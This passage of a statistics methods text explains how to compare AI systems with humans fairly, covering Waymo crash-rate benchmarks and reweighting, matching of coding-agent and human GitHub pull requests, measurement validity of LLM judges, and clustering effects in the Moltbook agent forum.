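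A mismatch within San Francisco matters much more, because Waymo drove mostly in the city while the human data also cover Oakland and other surrounding areas. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) gives a human rate of 5.86 per million miles for San Francisco County alone. Waymo's rate of 1.56 would be 73% lower than that, rather than 35% lower. The 73% isn't exact, because the two human rates cover different years and *Dynamic Benchmarks* counts only passenger vehicles. But 35% probably considerably understates how much less often Waymo's cars crash than people driving in the same city.

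### Reweighting by place and time

Even within one county, a robotaxi fleet goes to different places from the average driver, and at different hours. Chen and colleagues, who all worked at Waymo, divided each county into cells of about 1.3 square kilometers and computed the human crash rate in each. They then averaged these rates, weighting each cell by the fleet's miles there:

adjusted human benchmark = Σ (fleet miles in cell × human crash rate in cell) / total fleet miles

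The human crash rate in a cell is the number of human-driven vehicles that crashed there divided by the miles humans drove there. The benchmark averages these rates, weighting each cell by its share of the fleet's miles. This is the standardization used earlier for easy and hard code changes, with the agents' mix as the standard. The benchmark estimates how often average human drivers would crash if they drove where the fleet drives.

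Here is an invented example with two zones. The fleet has 34 crashes in 10 million miles, or 3.4 per million.

| | Human miles | Human crashes | Human rate per million | Fleet miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown | 100 million | 800 | 8 | 8 million |
| Suburbs | 900 million | 1,800 | 2 | 2 million |
| Total | 1,000 million | 2,600 | 2.6 | 10 million |

The fleet's rate is 31% higher than the overall human rate of 2.6, but half the adjusted benchmark of (8 × 8 + 2 × 2) / 10 = 6.8. The overall human rate mainly reflects how safe the suburbs are, because humans do most of their driving there.

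In San Francisco, this adjustment raised the human benchmark for police-reported crashes by 38%, from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. The increase was 14% in Phoenix and 21% in Los Angeles. The adjustment can also work against the fleet by lowering the benchmark. Waymo drove its first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco mainly in the Sunset, a neighborhood with relatively few crashes, and the adjusted benchmark was then below the county average.

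The same formula works for hours of the day, with time slots in place of cells. Between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., Waymo drove 40.5% of its San Francisco miles, while humans drove 24.1% of theirs. Human crashes with airbag deployments were 1.52 times as frequent per mile in those hours as on average. Reweighting all the time slots raised the human benchmark for such crashes by 16%. Chen and colleagues had to use 2016 human mileage for this adjustment and could not adjust for place and time together.

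A later Waymo study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, adjusted the human benchmark for both place and time. It combined crash records with hourly traffic data from the company Inrix and compared human drivers with 127 million driverless miles. Human crash rates peaked between midnight and 4 a.m., when they were 2.7 to 6.2 times the average on weekends. Humans drive only 1.5% of their miles overnight, while Waymo's overnight share is about four times as large. Human drivers with the fleet's mix of places and times would have crashed 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the overall human population, depending on the type of crash. Waymo's rate was 82% lower than this adjusted benchmark for crashes with any injury, 86% lower for airbag deployments and 90% lower for serious or fatal injuries.

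All four authors work for Waymo, so readers may wonder how much their adjustment affects the result. Without it, injury crashes would still be 69% to 75% lower. The IIHS study, which had no Waymo authors and did not adjust for time of day, found 81% fewer injury crashes, though it used different definitions.

Injury rates are also hard to compare because an automated car may have nobody in it to hurt. Jang found that 28% of automated cars' crashes involved an injury, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. Among automated cars with a passenger, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between automated cars and human drivers. Having fewer people at risk is a benefit of driverless cars, but it isn't evidence of better driving.

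Reweighting also can't remove differences within a cell or time slot. Two cars can cross the same square kilometer in the same hour, one on a quiet side street and the other on a busy main road. Weather can differ too, because Waymo suspends service in the heaviest fog and rain, and Chen and colleagues had no data on how many miles people drive in such conditions.

### Learning from crashes without mileage

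Most driverless firms publish no mileage, but researchers can still compare the kinds of crashes their cars have with the kinds human drivers have. Jang compared federal reports from all operators with a national sample of police-reported human crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for automated cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56.

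These ratios don't show how often either kind of crash happens. If a fleet's rear-end crashes doubled and nothing else changed, the share of every other type would fall. Jang says that the study compares the composition of crashes, not their rates.

Quasi-induced exposure approximates a crash rate by using the number of times a group's cars were hit from behind as a stand-in for how much they drove. It assumes that being hit from behind depends on exposure and not on how the driver behaves. The method divides the number of times the group's cars hit another car from behind by the number of times they were hit. For human drivers as a whole, the ratio is about 1, because nearly every two-car rear-end crash has a human driver in both the striking car and the struck car. Jang found a ratio of 0.121 for automated cars (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23).

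The IIHS data make it possible to check the assumption, since they include mileage. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind twice and were hit 13 times, a ratio of 0.15. Per mile, however, they hit others only 0.09 times as often as human drivers did. The two figures differ because Waymo's cars were also hit less often, at 0.60 times the human rate:

ratio of striking rates = (fleet's striking crashes / fleet's struck crashes) × ratio of struck rates = 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09

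Quasi-induced exposure gives the right answer only if the last ratio is 1. In this case it understated Waymo's advantage, although the counts are small and the confidence interval for the 0.60 just includes 1. If a fleet braked abruptly and got hit more often as a result, the method would make it look safer than it is. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) considers the method probably unsuitable for driverless cars, because the software controls all of the driving and could affect any type of crash.

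Matching crashes on their circumstances doesn't solve the problem either. In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles that had automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. They concluded that crashes were less likely with automated driving in most similar scenarios. Jang cites one of the exceptions, dawn or dusk, when the figure for automated driving was 5.25 times that for human driving.

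An ordinary case-control study compares cases that had the outcome with controls that did not, but here every vehicle had crashed. If the automated fleet had driven twice as many miles as we thought, its crash rate would halve, but the crashes in the dataset, the matched comparisons and the odds ratios would all stay the same. The data are therefore consistent with either a safe fleet or a dangerous one. Similarly, the dawn and dusk figure could mean that automated cars crash more per mile at those hours, or that they drive more then.

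### The RAVE checklist and the critics

Researchers from Waymo, its former competitor Cruise, IIHS, universities and insurers wrote the RAVE checklist to set standards for such studies. It has 15 recommendations, each divided into specific points. Among other things, it requires researchers to:

- deal with differences in reporting and match the units of crashes and exposure
- make reasonable choices that err on the side of underestimating the driverless system's safety
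- account for major sources of uncertainty
- describe the data, where the cars drove and whether a human supervised them
- explain the method in enough detail for others to repeat it
- take care when extending results from minor crashes to serious ones

Surprisingly, it recommends but does not require adjusting for differences in exposure, such as place and time, perhaps because the human mileage data are often missing. The IIHS study meets the main requirements, and counting the "maybe" crashes against Waymo is a good example of how to meet the second.

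Gizmodo pointed out that much of the data behind Waymo's safety figures comes from the company and that its employees co-wrote much of the research. Waymo replied that the papers are peer-reviewed and the raw data is available. In The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, the journalist Timothy Lee agreed that more outside analysis would be better but said that outsiders have the data to do it. The IIHS study has since provided such an analysis, though it isn't fully independent, because Teoh and Kidd wrote the checklist with Waymo employees and the mileage still comes from Waymo. Overstated mileage could explain the whole 68% reduction only if Waymo had reported more than three times the miles it drove.

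Gizmodo also objected that Waymo's cars had driven mostly in cities, which it considered safer than the conditions most drivers face. That is a good reason not to apply the results to freeways, but it doesn't undermine the IIHS comparison, which excluded freeways for human drivers too. Surface streets also have a higher fatal crash rate per mile than freeways.

The objection that there is too little data on deaths is stronger. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon, says in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that nobody has enough data to know anything about fatalities yet. The IIHS study found no fatal crashes among Waymo's driverless cars. At the human rate in the same areas, about 1.1 would be expected in 50 million miles, so a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have none about a third of the time.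 Waymo had passed 220 million miles by July 2026, but at the human rate, only about five fatal crashes would be expected over that distance.

Other critics question the human baseline. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* notes that the average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and that Koopman prefers to compare robotaxis with a "careful and competent" driver. Teoh and colleagues regard both comparisons as legitimate. The average is right for estimating what would happen if robotaxis replaced a cross-section of current driving, while a careful driver is a better standard for what we should expect of the technology. If careful drivers crashed half as often as the average, Waymo's rate in the IIHS study would still be 37% lower than theirs.

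The choice of human drivers to compare against matters more after reweighting by time, because human crash rates at 2 a.m. are high partly because of who is driving. For a passenger who would otherwise have taken a taxi, the relevant comparison is with taxi drivers, who aren't necessarily safer than other drivers. According to City Journal, Uber and Lyft drivers in New York had slightly higher crash rates than other drivers, and yellow cab drivers had higher rates still.

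### Applying the steps to forums and code

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the same problems affect other deployed AI systems, whose records often exist for monitoring rather than comparison. Most of the steps also apply to forums and software projects, but exposure is harder to measure there.

| Step | Forums | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Define the outcome | Same definition of a reply or a challenge | Same definition of a merge or a defect |
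| Count exposure | Posts that each member saw; no public record | Tasks that each party attempted; public records miss abandoned ones |
| Equalize reporting | Same deletion rules and data coverage | Same tests and level of review |
| Restrict | Same topics and period, though not the same site | Same projects and period |
| Reweight | By topic and length of thread | By type and difficulty of task |

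On GitHub, the reporting threshold is a problem whenever the outcome is a defect. Most agent pull requests get no review, so counting the defects that reviewers mention would make agents' code look better than it is. Running the same automated tests on all the code would fix this for the defects that tests can catch. A company could also use its own logs to count attempted tasks. Matching pull requests by type and project is a form of the reweighting described above.

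Moltbook has no public measure of exposure. Researchers can see what an agent wrote but not which posts it loaded at each heartbeat. The return rates given earlier for challenged authors, 1.2% on Moltbook and 40.9% on Reddit, are therefore shares of challenges received, not challenges seen. If people on Reddit saw every challenge and agents saw only about 3% of theirs, the two groups would be equally likely to answer a challenge they had seen. Moltbook's server logs should show which posts each agent requested, so Meta could probably settle the question by releasing them.

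## Matching agent and human work in the same setting

On GitHub, agents and humans change the same code in the same months, so researchers can compare them on a single platform. Many studies still pool all projects and kinds of tasks, as Pham and Ghaleb did in the merge rates they reported. Matching tries to improve on this by comparing each agent pull request with human ones that are similar in other ways that affect the outcome.

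### Ways to find comparable cases

Exact matching compares cases only if they are identical on chosen characteristics, such as the repository, the month and the type of task. It needs no statistical model, but the number of matches falls quickly as characteristics are added. Ten repositories, twelve months and five task types make 600 combinations, and many of these will contain only agent work or only human work. Researchers often deal with this by coarsening the characteristics, for example by matching on a size band of 50 to 200 lines instead of an exact number of lines.

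Researchers don't have to pair cases off. They can instead let the two groups share repositories, as Russo did, or compare agents with humans inside each repository and combine the results. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, took this last approach to find out how often merged code needs fixing. Within 30 days, a later pull request fixed the merged code in 3.68% of the agents' cases and 2.34% of the humans'. They combined the repositories with the Mantel–Haenszel formula:

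odds ratio = Σ(ad / n) / Σ(bc / n)

In each repository, a is the number of agent merges that needed a fix, b is the number that didn't, c and d are the same counts for human merges, and n is the total number of merges. A repository with only agent merges drops out because c and d are both zero. In the 218 repositories with both agent and human merges, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' code (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

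Nearest-neighbor matching suits characteristics measured on a scale. It pairs each case with the closest available partner, usually within a maximum distance called a caliper. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) used it to compare agent pull requests that change both application and deployment files with those that change only the application. Partners had to match exactly on four characteristics, including which agent did the work. Among the partners that met this requirement, the procedure chose the one with the closest number of files and rejected any more than 0.28 standard deviations away. It matched the largest pull requests first because they have the fewest potential partners and each match removes a partner from the pool.

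With dozens of characteristics, no partner is close on all of them. A propensity score reduces them to a single number:

e(x) = the probability that an agent did the task, given its characteristics x

A researcher typically estimates the propensity score with a logistic regression that predicts whether an agent or a human did each task. Among tasks with the same score, agents' tasks and humans' tasks have, on average, the same mix of the characteristics in the model. *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (2026) used propensity scores to match scientific papers with more and less AI-assisted writing. Within each journal and discipline, it estimated the scores, discarded papers with scores outside the range that both groups covered, and paired each remaining paper with the closest one from the other group.

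The scores can also be used to weight cases. In the earlier example, agents opened 80 of the 100 documentation fixes and 20 of the 100 features, so the scores are 0.8 and 0.2. Weighting each human case by e / (1 − e), where e is its score, makes a human documentation fix count 4 times and a human feature 0.25 times. The humans' 20 fixes and 80 features then count as 80 and 20, which matches the agents' mix. The humans' merge rate rises from 58% to 82%, the same as the agents'. Standardization gives the same answer by averaging the humans' merge rates in the two categories, weighted by the agents' mix. Weighting by a score is mainly useful when there are too many categories to standardize this way.

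### Checking balance and overlap

After matching, a researcher should check whether the two groups actually became similar. The usual measure is the standardized difference:

standardized difference = (agent mean − human mean) / √((agent variance + human variance) / 2)

It expresses the gap in standard deviations, and a common rule of thumb is that anything below 0.1 is good balance.

Significance tests are a poor way to check whether matching has made two groups similar. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) matched repositories that used Copilot with others that didn't. Before matching, the groups differed significantly in how much code their developers added (p = 0.008), and afterwards they didn't (p = 0.21). But the gap on the logarithmic scale had only fallen from 0.47 to 0.22, so nearly half of it remained.

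A low average difference can also hide large differences on individual characteristics. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), weighting lowered the mean standardized difference across 843 characteristics from 0.18 to 0.06, but 12 of them stayed above 0.2. Whether that matters depends on which 12 they are. A balance table also can't show differences that nobody measured. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) matched projects that adopted the coding agent Cursor with similar ones that hadn't, and found acceptable but imperfect balance. It also concluded that adoption probably doesn't depend on anything observable on GitHub. If so, balance on GitHub's records is only weak evidence that the two groups are comparable.

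Propensity scores make a lack of overlap easy to see. If agents do every task of a certain kind, those tasks have a score of 1 and there are no human cases to compare them with. Researchers often trim the sample by dropping tasks with scores close to 0 or 1.

*Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows how little of a raw difference can remain after adjusting for the agent, the type of task, the size of the change and the project's activity. The paper compares 71,677 agent pull requests with and without a line crediting a co-author. The line appeared in 1.2% of Codex's pull requests and 95.7% of Devin's, so it mostly indicates which agent did the work. Before adjustment, the merge rate was 21.8 percentage points lower for pull requests with the line, but 23.7 points higher when Codex was removed from the data.

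| Scores kept | Pull requests left | Adjusted difference in merge rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 36,599 | −1.3 points (−5.6 to +2.6) |
| 0.05 to 0.95 | 18,893 | +1.1 points (−1.9 to +4.0) |
| 0.10 to 0.90 | 11,678 | +1.7 points (−0.9 to +4.6) |

The estimate changes sign as the trimming gets stricter, and none of the three estimates is distinguishable from zero. Each row also describes a different population. The strictest trimming keeps only 16% of the pull requests, those for which the presence of the line was hardest to predict. A researcher who trims should therefore report what kinds of pull requests remain, as well as how many.

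### What not to match on

Agent and human pull requests should not be matched on everything in the record, because some characteristics of a pull request result from who wrote it. Suppose a project gives 100 tasks to humans and 100 equally difficult ones to agents, and the agents tend to write larger changes. Maintainers merge 90% of small changes and 50% of large ones, no matter who wrote them.

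| | Small changes merged | Large changes merged | Total merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 82% |
| Agents | 36 of 40 | 30 of 60 | 66% |

Giving the tasks to agents results in 16 fewer merges per hundred. A researcher who matched on the size of the change would find no difference, because the agents fail by writing too much code. Matching on size can also pair unlike tasks. For example, an agent's long-winded 200-line solution to an easy problem might be matched with a human's 200-line solution to a hard one.

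The safest characteristics to match on are those settled before work started, such as the repository, the date, the text of the bug report and the person who launched the agent. The number of lines, the number of commits, the tests, the description and the reviewers' comments come later. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, for instance, matched on whether a pull request included tests, which its author could have decided after seeing how much the change affected.

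Size is the difficult case because it can differ for two reasons. People may give agents bigger jobs, which would make size a confounder, or agents may write more code for the same job, which would make it part of the effect. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) treats size as a confounder when comparing agents with humans from the same repositories and months. It measures maintenance by counting the commits that followed each merge within 90 days and dividing by the number of lines changed. The median was 0.5 follow-up commits per 100 lines for Claude Code and 5.3 for humans, which looks like a tenfold advantage for Claude Code.

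The median Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines, and the median human one changed 52. Multiplying the rates of follow-up commits per changed line by these sizes gives about 2.5 follow-up commits for Claude Code and 2.8 for humans, though this is rough because medians don't multiply exactly. Almost all of Claude Code's advantage therefore comes from dividing by a larger number of lines. Kraishan also counted follow-up commits only on the file that the pull request changed most, but divided by the lines changed in all its files, so spreading a change over more files makes it look easier to maintain. Dividing by size is reasonable if Claude Code got bigger jobs. But if it wrote 495 lines where a person would have written 52, the project still has to maintain all 495, and the score shouldn't improve with each extra line.

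The finished pull requests can't show which of these happened. A study without information from before the work began, such as the original bug report, should at least give the result with and without adjustment for size.

### How VeeReview built its pairs

*VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) is the most carefully documented attempt so far to match agent and human pull requests. It compares how often agents and humans supply evidence, such as tests, that their changes work. Before the main analysis, Dautovi and Wu preregistered the hypothesis that agents would do so less often.

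One study drew 3,760 agent pull requests from AIDev and looked for a human pull request to match each one, in the same repository and created within 90 days before or after it. It gave priority to matches in the same size band, with bands fixed in advance at under 50 changed lines, 50 to 200, 200 to 1,000, 1,000 to 5,000, and above 5,000. If several candidates were in the same band, it chose the one created closest in time. If none was, it chose the one closest in size on a logarithmic scale, which compares sizes by ratio.

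Dautovi and Wu used each human pull request in at most one pair, because reuse would make the sample look larger than it was. The order of matching therefore mattered, since an early pair could use up the only good match for a later case. They started with the repositories that had the most cases to match. Matching in the sample's original order would have lost about 35 pairs in every thousand.

They also took more trouble than most to keep agents out of the human group. They excluded:

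- accounts that GitHub or their own list identified as bots
- every pull request in AIDev, including those outside their sample
- anyone who had launched an agent in the same repository, even for pull requests with no trace of one

These rules excluded most of the agent pull requests. Of the 3,760, 2,194 had no eligible human partner and 102 had no usable size, which left 1,464 pairs. VeeReview produced complete results for 1,454 of these pairs, which came from 741 repositories and covered 39% of the original agent pull requests. The agent pull requests that remained differed from those that were excluded.

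| Agent pull requests | Kept in a pair | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Written by Codex | 29.5% | 78.5% |
| Link to an issue | 29.7% | 5.6% |
| Include tests | 32.5% | 45.8% |
| Merged | 55.8% | 79.4% |

If a project's only developer works through Codex, there is no human work to match with the agent's, so the whole project is dropped from the comparison. VeeReview's results apply to projects that have contributions from both agents and people who don't use them. They provide little evidence about the solo projects that supplied much of the agents' work.

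Matching also left clear differences between the two sides. The standardized differences below follow from the published percentages.

| | Agents | Humans | Standardized difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to an issue | 29.7% | 11.6% | 0.46 |
| Include tests | 32.5% | 23.7% | 0.20 |
| Median lines changed | 84 | 65 | |
| Mean lines changed | 1,259 | 466 | |

Size was a matching criterion, but only 55.6% of the pairs share a size band, so size is still unbalanced. Issue links and tests were not criteria. Whoever opens a pull request usually decides on both, which is a good argument for leaving them out, but they need attention when the outcome is evidence of testing.

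### What VeeReview found

VeeReview bases its checks on the V-Model, a systems engineering scheme that pairs each level of design with a level of testing. It checks whether a pull request contains evidence that the change meets its stated requirement, an end-to-end test for any change to the whole system, an integration test for any changed interface, and a unit test for any changed logic. A language model does the first three checks using the code and the pull request's description. A fixed rule does the unit-test check using the changed files and the names of other files in the repository, so the description's wording can't affect the result.

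A pull request counts as checked on a question if it contains both the work and the matching evidence. The rates below cover only pull requests to which the question applied.

| Evidence | Decided by | Agents checked | Humans checked | Gap in points | Gap after standardizing for issue links, tests and size | Gap after standardizing for issue links and size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Model | 26.8% | 10.0% | +16.8 | +6.8 | +7.2 |
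| System | Model | 33.0% | 15.0% | +18.0 | +10.7 | +12.7 |
| Interface | Model | 28.0% | 11.7% | +16.3 | +10.8 | +13.0 |
| Unit test | Rule | 57.7% | 51.6% | +6.1 | −1.2 | +3.1 |

Contrary to the hypothesis, the agents did better than the humans on all four questions. The preregistered measure was slightly different, the share of pull requests with work but no check. It also favored agents on all four questions, by 3.3 to 13.3 points, though the difference for interfaces wasn't statistically significant in the main model. Dautovi and Wu had planned to reject their hypothesis only if they found no difference on any question. They acknowledge that this plan was flawed because it didn't allow for a difference in the opposite direction.

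Dautovi and Wu then standardized both groups to their combined mix of issue links, tests and size. The groups overlapped well, since combinations of these characteristics with at least five pull requests from each group carried 98.9% of the weight. Standardization removed 34% to 60% of the gap on the three questions the model judged. On the unit-test question, the 95% confidence interval includes zero whether the adjustment includes tests (−3.9 to +2.4) or not (−0.4 to +7.1).

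The 34% to 60% does not measure how much of the agents' lead is spurious. The unit-test rule gives credit when the pull request contains a test file, so holding tests constant removes most of what the question is about. An issue link likewise supplies part of the evidence on requirements. The timing of the link is also unclear. Copilot linked an issue in 80.7% of its pull requests and Codex in 1.0%, probably in part because maintainers assign issues to Copilot, so Copilot's links may well reflect how the task began rather than anything the agent wrote.

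The unit-test gap also depends on the denominator. The unit-test question applied to 73.9% of the agents' pull requests and 79.4% of the humans', because more of the agents' pull requests did not change the program's logic. When all pull requests are counted, 42.6% of the agents' and 40.9% of the humans' were checked, which narrows the gap from 6.1 points to 1.7.

### Why the measure undermines the finding

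Matching makes the tasks more comparable, but the result still depends on measuring the outcome equally well for both groups. Dautovi and Wu tested their instrument on 25 pull requests that two people had labelled independently. They had required 80% agreement on every question. After the two raters and Dautovi settled their disagreements, the instrument's labels matched the resulting labels on requirements for 4% of the pull requests, on systems for 32%, on interfaces for 60% and on unit tests for 44%.

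The raters didn't agree with each other either. Their kappa was 0.154, where

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Dautovi and Wu had set a minimum of 0.61. With raters this far apart, the test can't tell us how much of the disagreement is the instrument's fault. It may be that people don't share a clear idea of what counts as evidence that a system works.

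The language model was also inconsistent, changing 25% of its answers when Dautovi and Wu reran it on identical input. Consistent answers can still be wrong. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, five runs of a language model had correlations above 0.99, which shows only that the measurement is repeatable. The unit-test rule always gives the same answer for the same input, yet it agreed with the human labels less than half the time, perhaps because it accepts any existing test file with a similar name.

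Random errors would mostly make a difference between the groups harder to detect. The greater danger is that the model may recognize agents' evidence more easily than humans'. Let T be the true share of pull requests with a proper check and s the share of those that the model recognizes. If the model never credits a check that isn't there, the measured rate is s × T. Suppose T is 40% for both groups, but the model recognizes 70% of the agents' checks, because agents describe them at length, and only 30% of the humans'. The measured rates are then 28% and 12%, almost exactly what VeeReview found for interfaces, even though both groups in this example have the same true rate.

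Some of the evidence fits this explanation. The gap averages 17.0 points on the questions the model judged and 6.1 on the one decided by rule. The model also cited evidence that VeeReview couldn't find in the pull request, and it did so about twice as often for humans as for agents. Counting all of those cases as checked would reduce the agents' lead across all pull requests from 14.4 to 8.9 points on requirements, from 11.7 to 7.4 on systems and from 9.3 to 2.9 on interfaces.

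Dautovi and Wu conclude that a measure like theirs partly reflects how a pull request is presented. That is plausible, but the contrast with the rule doesn't establish it, because the rule and the model measure different things. Agents might really be better than people at end-to-end tests and no better at unit tests. The human labels don't help much, because the estimated effect of the instrument's errors depends on which labels are used. By the jointly settled labels, the errors added 20 points to the agents' lead, enough to account for all the standardized gaps. By one rater's original labels they added 11 points, and by the other's they subtracted 1. A direct test would be to give the model the same code with a long description, a short one and none, and see whether its answers change.

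Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also used a language model, to decide whether a later pull request fixed the earlier one, but they validated it much more successfully. Its agreement with a human was κ = 0.78 on the agents' cases. They also checked 30 of the fixes it had identified for agents and 30 for humans, and 27 were genuine in each group. With samples this small, the true shares could still differ. If the share of genuine fixes were at the bottom of its 95% confidence interval for agents (74%) and at the top for humans (97%), agents' code would need fixing about 1.2 times as often as humans', instead of 1.6.

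A bigger problem may be that the fixes analyzed all came from AIDev, which covers agents' pull requests much more fully than humans' (Kraishan calls the human part a sample). People made 89.1% of the fixes to human code but only 27.4% of those to agents' code, so missing human pull requests would hide more of the fixes to human code. If AIDev contained only half of the fixes that people made, the true rates would be about 4.7% for agents' code and 4.4% for humans'. Comparing within repositories can't correct for this, because the coverage gaps are within the repositories too.

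### Matching on the person as well

Two pull requests in the same repository can come from its founder and from a stranger, and this difference matters a great deal for merge rates. In Yoshioka and colleagues' statistical models, submitter characteristics, such as followers and past reviews, accounted for 69% of the explanatory power for human pull requests and 76% for agent pull requests. Much of this came from whether the submitter also merged or closed the pull request, presumably because people rarely reject their own work.

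Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, matched agent and human pull requests by author. They found 743 closed pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code between its release on 24 February 2025 and 30 April 2025. For each developer and repository, they then sampled the same number of pull requests that the developer had made without it. They dropped 176 agent pull requests that had no match, which left 567 of each kind, from 157 projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the agent pull requests and 91.0% of the human ones.

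A simple model shows what this design achieves. Suppose the outcome of a pull request is the sum of an author effect, a task effect and an agent effect:

Y = author + task + α × agent

where "agent" is 1 for work done with Claude Code and 0 otherwise. Subtracting a developer's average without the agent from the same developer's average with it gives:

difference = α + (average task effect of delegated work − average task effect of other work)

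The author term cancels because the developer's skill, reputation and permission to merge are the same on both sides, as long as they don't change over the period. The term in brackets remains because the developer still chose which tasks to delegate.

Developers used Claude Code more for some kinds of work than for others. Among merged pull requests, 18.8% of those made with Claude Code involved tests, compared with 4.5% of the same developers' other pull requests. For refactoring, which reorganizes code without changing what it does, the shares were 24.9% and 14.9%. The two groups had similar shares of bug fixes and similar shares of new features. More of the agent pull requests had multiple purposes (39.9%, compared with 12.2% of the others), although that could be due to the agent as much as the developer.

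These figures don't show the direction of the bias. The agent's true disadvantage is larger than 7.2 points if developers delegate chores that nobody objects to, and smaller if they delegate things they don't much need or just want to try out the tool. At least five of the 92 rejected agent pull requests existed only to trigger automated checks, and another developer wrote that the purpose of theirs was to try Claude Code.

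Matching on the author also made it harder to match on time. There weren't enough other pull requests from the same ten weeks, so Watanabe and colleagues went back as far as April 2024. Only 238 of the 567 human pull requests date from the same weeks as the agents' work. Maintainers merged 87.0% of these, compared with an implied 94% or so of the older ones. Watanabe and colleagues consider the 87.0% consistent with the full result, but using only the 238 cuts the gap from 7.2 to 3.2 points (rough 95% confidence interval for agents minus humans, −8 to +2). More than half of the agents' apparent disadvantage may therefore come from comparing different periods.

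An advantage of the older pull requests is that Claude Code can't have written them. A developer who started using it in March may also have used it for unlabeled work, so Dautovi and Wu excluded anyone who had launched an agent in the same repository. Watanabe and colleagues needed those people for their comparison. No public dataset offers both safeguards, so a researcher has to choose between comparing different people and risking hidden agent work in the human group. Comparing the same people seems better for merge rates, which depend heavily on the submitter, but hidden agent work is probably the greater worry for something like coding style.

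Sample sizes also shrink quickly in within-author designs. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) compared 487 AI-assisted coding sessions with 1,874 unassisted ones, but only 22 developers had both kinds, and only seven of them had at least 50 commits in each group.

To measure the delegation term, researchers need information from before the developer chose. A team could have its developers estimate how difficult each task is, and how much they care about it, before deciding whether to use an agent. Matching on those estimates as well as on the author would capture at least part of the hunch that GitHub doesn't record. The team could also run a small randomized experiment by flipping a coin to decide whether to use an agent on tasks where the developer has no strong preference.

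## Concentrated activity, shared authorship and dropout

Matching can make agent and human posts more alike, but a thousand matched posts may still come from a few sources. On a forum like Moltbook, a post belongs to an account, an operator runs the account, and a model writes the text. One operator can run many accounts, and one model can write for thousands of operators. The question "How often do agents mention religion?" therefore has several correct answers, depending on whether we average over posts, accounts, operators or models.

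### Averages over posts, accounts and operators

In the invented example from the first section, religious talk appears in 5% of posts on Moltbook and 1% of posts on Reddit. Suppose the Moltbook sample has 1,000 posts. A hundred agents wrote nine each, and 1% of those 900 posts mention religion. One very active agent wrote the other 100, and 41 of them mention religion. The total is 9 + 41 = 50 religious posts, or 5%. But if every agent counts equally, the average rate per agent is (100 × 1% + 41%) / 101 = 1.4%, which is close to Reddit's 1%.

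The 5% is right for somebody who wants to know what visitors to the forum will read, and the 1.4% is right for somebody who wants to know what a typical agent writes. If m is the number of posts an account wrote and y is the share of them that mention religion, the two averages differ by:

average over posts − average over accounts = Cov(m, y) / average m

The covariance, Cov(m, y), is positive when busier accounts mention religion more often. If busy accounts mention it as often as the rest, the covariance is zero and the two averages are equal.

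Counting every account equally can make the problem worse if one operator runs many accounts. For example, the operator of the very active agent might spread the same 100 posts over 50 accounts, while everyone else runs one account each.

| | Average over posts | Average over accounts | Average over operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator uses one account | 5.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| The operator uses 50 accounts | 5.0% | 14.3% | 1.4% |

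The average over accounts has risen tenfold, even though nobody has written anything different. This could easily happen on Moltbook, where some owners have many accounts.

Claims about AI models need yet another unit. If four models write all the posts, a study has a sample of four models, however many accounts it covers. In the simplest case, where every unit at a given level contributes equally, the variance of an average is roughly:

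V(models) / number of models + V(operators) / number of operators + V(accounts) / number of accounts + V(posts) / number of posts

Here V is the variance at each level. Collecting more posts shrinks only the last term. If models differ in how often they mention religion with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, a sample of four models contributes 2/√4 = 1 point to the standard error, even with a million posts. A researcher can ignore this between-model term only if the conclusions are limited to those four models.

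### The design effect

The design effect is the factor by which resemblance between posts by the same author increases the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In this formula, m is the number of posts per author and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if posts by the same author are no more alike than posts by different authors, and 1 if each author's posts all have the same value on the measure. With 15 posts per author and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 2.4. A thousand posts then provide about as much information as 417 independent ones, and the margin of error should be 1.5 times as wide as the usual formula gives.

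When some authors write far more than others, m should be the size-weighted average Σm² / Σm. This is the average number of posts by the author of a randomly chosen post, and it can be many times larger than the ordinary average.

Cha and Kim encountered this problem in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*. They used a language model to find strong identity claims, meaning posts that speak for AI agents as a group and, for example, assert what agents are owed. These claims appeared in 11.9% of 236 posts about legal and regulatory news and 3.0% of 300 ordinary posts. A test that treats every post as independent gives p = 0.0001. But a single author wrote 46% of the 28 legal-news posts that made such claims, and a regression that accounts for similarity among posts by the same author gives p = 0.21.

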